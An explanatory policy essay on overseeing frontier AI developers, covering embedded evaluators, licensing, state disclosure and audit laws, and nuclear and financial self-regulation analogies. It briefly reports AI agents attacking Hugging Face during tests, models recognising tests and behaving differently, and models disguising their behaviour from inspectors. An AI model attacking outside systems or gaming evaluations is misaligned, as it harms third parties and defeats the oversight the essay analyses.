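In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem in the months between audits, and might also pass on a warning like the one that did not reach OpenAI's leaders in May.

Her value would depend on what the company lets her say. If she needs permission to publish, outsiders may learn nothing until the problem becomes public some other way. Like METR's investigators at OpenAI, she also has a reason to be tactful if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

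On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

State law could give such promises a little force. California already forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer could violate that rule by announcing that its evaluators can see every safety test while secretly withholding the worst results. But it could still cancel the arrangement openly, since that would mislead nobody.

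### Does anyone need a licence?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to do this, but Congress has not created one.

From January 2027, New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles licensing, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not mention safety evidence or any power to refuse a developer whose model seems dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. Illinois has a similar rule.

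China comes closer, because its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a government filing for publicly available services that could influence opinion, and in practice companies need clearance before they launch. The rules mainly cover content and apply to services offered to the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without clearance.

The United States already requires permission to sell AI in one narrow field, medical devices. Rost reports that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The agency can also order recalls and withdraw authorisation. This works fairly well because most of the devices do one task, such as finding tumours on scans, so reviewers can compare each device's answers with the correct ones. None of the authorised devices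 used generative AI. A general-purpose model is harder to review this way because it can do thousands of tasks, and nobody has a complete list of the dangerous ones.

The best argument for licensing is that a regulator can refuse permission before anyone gets hurt. This matters most if an AI developer's first serious failure could be catastrophic. But a regulator that can't tell whether a model is safe could approve a dangerous one or hold back a useful one for years. Licensing could also protect large developers from smaller competitors that cannot afford the paperwork.

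The timing of the licence matters too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, so a licence required only for public release would not have prevented the attack. If a licence were required for training, a regulator would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. Requiring separate permission for risky internal tests would address both problems, but officials would have to understand the tests well enough to judge whether they were adequately isolated.

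### One promise, weakened in March

Suppose a large developer called Tarn promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. In early 2028 the testers are still getting past them. On 1 March Tarn's managers change the framework so that they can approve a release themselves. They release the model on 31 March.

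| Check | What people outside Tarn learn | Who could stop the release? | Cost to Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | The new rule and Tarn's reason for it, by 31 March | No public body under these laws | Up to $1 million for a first violation, but only if Tarn misleads people or breaks the framework in force |
| Illinois audit | Whether Tarn followed its rules, perhaps months later | Nobody | The same penalties, if the state sues |
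| California's certified verifiers | Only what Tarn hires them to assess | Nobody | None for staying out |
| EU Act and Code | The AI Office sees the new rule by about 8 March, if Tarn has signed the Code | The Commission, within the EU | Up to 3% of turnover if Tarn breaks the Act |
| Embedded evaluator | The failed tests, if Tarn lets the evaluator disclose them | Tarn's own managers | No legal penalty for ignoring the evaluator |
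| A licence that depends on the outside test | The regulator sees the failed test before release | The regulator | No release until Tarn passes |

The three states give a developer 30 days to publish and justify an important change to its framework, so Tarn can wait until the day of the release. Its managers would violate the law if they broke the old promise while it was in place, but they can release the same model legally if they change the promise first, as long as they give an honest reason and follow any procedure the framework sets for changing it.

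An employee could warn a state before a developer makes public that it has weakened its safety framework. California and Illinois protect staff who handle safety incidents when they give such warnings, if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Without a warning, the attorney general may learn of the change only when the public does. A state could amend its law to require developers to publish any weakening of a framework at least 30 days before relying on it. Customers and officials would then have time to object, though they would still have no power to stop the release.

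The penalties also differ greatly in how well they deter. Suppose Tarn has revenue of $40 billion a year and releasing the model now, rather than waiting for the safeguards to pass, is worth $60 million. A $1 million fine would not change its decision even if Tarn were certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would be

0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

so a 5% chance of paying it would be enough to cancel the gain. But this works only if Tarn has broken the Act. The Commission might have to show that the new framework no longer reduced the risk enough, which is much harder than showing that Tarn changed it.

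### Who is able to check?

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids audit fees that depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. An auditor that wants to keep a large client may understate a serious problem, even if nobody asks it to.

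The law could reduce this pressure by having the state assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which every large developer contributes. Illinois and New York already charge developers for the cost of running their schemes, so neither would need a new way to collect the money. Developers might object that they should be able to choose who sees their most sensitive files. The law could let them reject an auditor for a genuine conflict of interest or poor security, but not for a reputation for being strict.

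Finding competent auditors is harder because few people outside the developers have worked on the most capable models. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. Many of those experts will probably have worked for a developer, and some might still own shares in it. The law requires the auditor to disclose such conflicts, but its ban on financial interests appears to cover only the audit organisation, not each member of its team.

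Auditors' tools may even come from the company they are checking. According to the article on the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's website, when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it analysed the records with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor should repeat at least part of such an analysis with human reviewers or another company's model, though using a related model does not make METR's findings wrong.

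Rost raises a more basic problem: recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even an auditor with access to the model's weights, its training logs and every document could still get a misleading test result. This is a strong reason not to rely on test scores alone, but a weaker objection to auditing the company, because an auditor can still check whether staff ran the tests they promised, reported the results and kept the safeguards switched on.

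Regulators need technical staff even if private auditors do most of the checking. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents requires expertise that governments currently struggle to provide. Just running a registry can be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a state agency's estimate that a 2025 version of the bill would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. Maryland's law on genetic genealogy required licences, but the health department lacked the money and never started issuing them.

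A regulator can fund its work with fees from developers, as New York's office will from the start. It can also hire outside experts for a difficult case, as the AI Act allows. It still needs some experts of its own, because officials who cannot follow an audit report cannot tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. At Randox, accreditation assessors had access to the laboratory and still missed manipulated data. State officials who see only a redacted report on an AI developer would find manipulation harder to detect.

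## Do the lessons from other industries carry over to frontier AI?

Frontier AI has most of the problems that weakened voluntary codes in other industries and little of the outside pressure that kept a few codes going. Comparing it with the US nuclear industry on the seven conditions that seem to help self-regulation hold shows this most clearly.

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
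|---|---|---|
| Breaches are visible | INPO inspects and grades every site | Each company mostly decides what outsiders see |
| Someone the firm needs can punish it | The licensing authority and the industry's insurer | Cloud companies, chip makers and insurers might, but have little reason to |
| Members are few and stable | Yes, though start-ups are arriving | A few leaders, with open-weight and foreign rivals |
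| The firm suffers from the harm | Largely, since an accident wrecks the plant | Partly, since a model can harm people far from its developer |
| A law is a credible threat | The regulator can already close a plant | Weak in Washington for most of 2026, stronger in Europe |
| Someone independent can revise the rules | The regulator sets its own minimum | Developers rewrite their own frameworks |
| Failures are small enough to learn from | Three Mile Island was | So far, but nobody knows about the next one |

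### A few leaders, with rivals close behind

In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the policy scholar David Victor argues that a consortium of a few firms could control most of the frontier market. That should make AI easier to organise than the chemical industry.

Firms outside the consortium could still undermine it. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, let anyone download their models. Ansari finds that retraining a downloaded model can remove its safeguards. A code that binds the leading American companies would not apply to a copy that someone runs on their own computer.

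Chinese developers have little reason to join a group whose best-known advocate, Dario Amodei, also wants to widen the American lead. China Daily, a state newspaper, replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### Who could punish a developer?

Console makers could keep an unrated game off the market. The nearest equivalent in AI is a cloud company, which rents developers the computers they need. Ansari cites proposals for cloud companies to record how developers use the computers they rent, check developers' claims and cut off those that break the rules. Ansari also examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling deployed models and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them.

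The cloud companies' financial interests are a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the technology is. Google rents out computers and also builds frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Console makers had a similar conflict of interest when they enforced age ratings but earned a commission on loot boxes.

Nvidia's chips power the vast majority of AI systems, so it may have even more influence. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings about AI "irresponsible", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Nvidia also sells more chips when developers train more models.

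Some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, as Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk has no premium to raise when a developer is careless. Even a willing insurer would care about only part of the harm. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is $1 billion a year on average. An insurer with $50 billion can lose only that much, so its average loss is

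0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

and its premium would reflect a twentieth of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would raise the $50 billion, though probably not to $1 trillion.

Customers also focus on risks to themselves. A bank will ask whether an AI agent could damage the bank, but it has less reason to pay extra for a model that is unlikely to attack someone else. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* concludes that customer demand is too weak to bring enough investment in safety.

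The threat of legislation was also weak for most of 2026. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and Victor thinks the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. The threat grew somewhat in November, when Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that the results made safety legislation more likely. If developers behave better in 2027, the election may be part of the reason.

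### What staff know and outsiders don't

Outside evaluators usually depend on a developer's permission to see a model, and they get access under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The developer's own staff see much more. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting. "Many" is imprecise, and the employees could be wrong, but an insurer or state official would not have learned of their concern from the companies' published frameworks.

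### Accidents that teach, and rules that age

Sam Altman has said that accidents are unavoidable with any new technology, and that learning quickly from small ones may help the industry avoid catastrophic ones. OpenAI did learn from the attack on Hugging Face. But his approach depends on a small accident coming first, and a model's abilities can improve suddenly, so the first accident might not be small.

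On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards designed to protect data for decades. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, so it did no immediate damage, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A practical attack could have exposed private data around the world before any developer had time to tighten its rules.

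Laws can become outdated just as quickly. Ansari describes how a developer could use less computing power to train a model and more to produce each answer. An ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ calculations of training might then need only 10²⁴, far below the threshold in California's law. The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that some of its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028.

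Developers can rewrite their own frameworks in weeks, but they have used this freedom to weaken promises as well as update tests. Frontier AI needs an independent body that can revise its rules quickly, and so far it has none.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Most people who understand how frontier models work are employed by the companies that build them. Victor warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. Voluntary arrangements can also start sooner. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, while Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028.

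David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". He argues that binding rules would protect the largest developers from competition because they can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take up 0.025% of revenue at a company with $40 billion in revenue, but 20% at one with $50 million.

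Trump says that strict rules could let China catch up. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg thinks the market already gives developers a reason to be careful.

Trump and Huang think others have exaggerated the danger of frontier AI. If they are right, there is little need for any new rules, voluntary or not. Victor takes the danger seriously and thinks the companies are best placed to understand it. His argument is stronger, but it is only a reason to have the companies' experts help design and run the checks, not to leave the companies free to ignore the results.

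Sacks's objection depends partly on how a law is written. The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same $10 million would be at most 2% of revenue. Capture can also happen without a law. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" when they planned their own standards body. Smaller firms would have even less say in a private body's rules than in a law.

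The argument about China is harder to answer. A pause that binds only American companies could let a developer with weaker safeguards take the lead. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China so that American companies have time to be careful. This might work for a while, depending on how large their lead is and whether they can keep their models from being copied or stolen.

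### The case for binding rules

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the statement later became evidence in the antitrust lawsuit against the companies.

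In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would include standard tests, independent assessments, incident reports and required evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had concentrated on outside evaluators and coordination between companies and governments. On 30 November he asked Congress for five rules, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out:

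1. Developers assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as staff.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build later ones.
5. The government can block training or use if a model's abilities outrun its safeguards.

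Anthropic's plan shows why Amodei wants a law. The company intends to try a wait of 14 days, but it wants Congress to require 60 to 90. Amodei says that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a 90-day lead would lose about a sixth of it by waiting 14 days, but two-thirds or more by waiting 60 to 90. If every American developer had to wait, their order would stay the same and each could accept a much longer delay.

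The same free-rider problem helps explain why four developers weakened their promises to pause. Amodei, whose company Anthropic was one of the four, argues that one company's retreat from voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, and that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

Some people who distrust the companies also support binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) draws on financial regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but are no substitute for public oversight.

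A regulator with the power to block a model could still misjudge it or block it for political reasons. The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for duties an official can check without a perfect safety test, such as the waiting period or access for evaluators.

### Do the companies mean it?

There are good reasons to suspect Amodei of self-interest. The costs of regulation fall more heavily on smaller rivals, and the export controls he wants would hurt Chinese rivals. Anthropic had also gone public two weeks before his November essay, so he had new shareholders to reassure. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. They were recovering from a fall the previous week, so the delay may not explain the rise, but it evidently did not scare investors away.

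Parts of the proposal are hard to explain as pure self-interest. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules, whereas a company mainly seeking protection would want compliance to shield it from liability. He would also let states set stricter rules than Congress does, and give the government the power to stop his own company's training, which is a much greater risk to Anthropic than the cost of paperwork.

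A developer can sincerely fear its technology and also prefer a law that slows its rivals. Australia's life insurers may have had similarly mixed motives when they welcomed a ban on using genetic results. Whether a company keeps supporting a bill after amendments remove the parts that help it would be a better test of sincerity than the essays. No company has yet faced that test, because Congress had passed no new AI safety law by early December.

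### Copying the nuclear operators' institute

INPO is an obvious model for AI. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI firms increasingly understand that one firm's accident could hurt them all, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation, and conclude that industry groups can make an important contribution to AI safety.

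Victor would have experts from different companies review each other's work through an independent body. But he expects few developers to lend a rival their best engineers or risk revealing trade secrets. The electricity companies that founded INPO mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by helping each other. Victor would instead recruit engineers who worry about AI and pay them well enough to stay.

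Safety also made money for nuclear operators. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites 1998 research that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive said recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. AI developers, by contrast, may have to delay a product to make it safer. Some safety work makes AI more reliable and easier to sell, but developers already have a commercial reason to do that work.

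The companies' own plan instead borrows from the brokerage industry. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar idea that month, so the administration has not been uniformly opposed to oversight.

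By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would be funded the way FINRA is, but would have no government supervisor. The new body might still produce useful tests, but a company that failed one could ignore the result unless failing mattered to customers or had legal consequences.

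Several proposals would use financial incentives to create the missing pressure. An article on the University of Oxford's law blogs suggests making AI firms share liability for each other's accidents, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers form a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which could profit from a larger insurance market.

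A mutual insurer would come closer to INPO than a standards body alone, because each developer would have its own money at risk when another was careless. But nuclear operators share the cost of accidents because a federal statute requires it. AI developers with good safety records might refuse to insure those with bad ones, and the latter might prefer to go without insurance. A law requiring coverage would stop them from opting out.

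Another nuclear comparison is with the IAEA, the UN agency that inspects nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would eventually monitor safeguards and try out inspections of data centres. Such an agency could reach foreign developers that an American industry body cannot, but only if their governments let inspectors in.

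### An agreed slowdown and antitrust law

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until researchers could better understand and monitor their models. Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower number means better prediction. If a model always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

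A perplexity limit is easier to check than a promise to be careful, as long as every developer measures perplexity on the same text with the same method. But it wouldn't capture abilities that a model gains from using more computing power on each answer.

A joint promise by AI companies to slow down would be legally risky, because a court could treat it as an illegal agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts this with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The research promise is much easier to defend, but it leaves the competitive pressure in place. A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection. Embedding evaluators needs no agreement between rivals, which may be why Anthropic could commit to it first.

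Regulators have some reason to be suspicious when competitors meet to discuss safety, because the companies can use the meetings to agree to do less about it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman has said that developers need not wait for an exemption to start improving public confidence. That is true of research and audits, but much less clearly true of Pachocki's common limits.

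### Where the comparison with genetics fails

Consumer genetics companies made promises to their own customers, so the FTC could act when a company broke its promises. But a developer's AI agent can harm people who never bought anything from the company or read its policies, and laws against deceiving customers do little to protect them.

Unlike DNA samples, AI models can interfere with an inspection by disguising what they do. An inspector of an AI developer therefore has to doubt the evidence as well as the company.

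In forensic genetics, a direct DNA comparison can expose a genealogist's mistake before a trial. AI safety evaluators have no similar check to show whether a model is dangerous in situations nobody tested.

Reform as slow as that in genetics would be more dangerous in AI, because AI changes faster. The problem that Australia's insurance law addressed stayed much the same size during the seven years before the law. Language models have improved greatly in the seven years since 2019, when even the best struggled to keep a short story consistent.

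Foreign competitors also matter less in genetic testing than in AI. A Chinese DNA-testing company with a poor privacy policy does not expose the records of Ancestry's customers in Ohio, but a dangerous AI model could harm people there wherever its developer is based. Even a well-enforced American law would therefore leave part of the risk from AI unaddressed.
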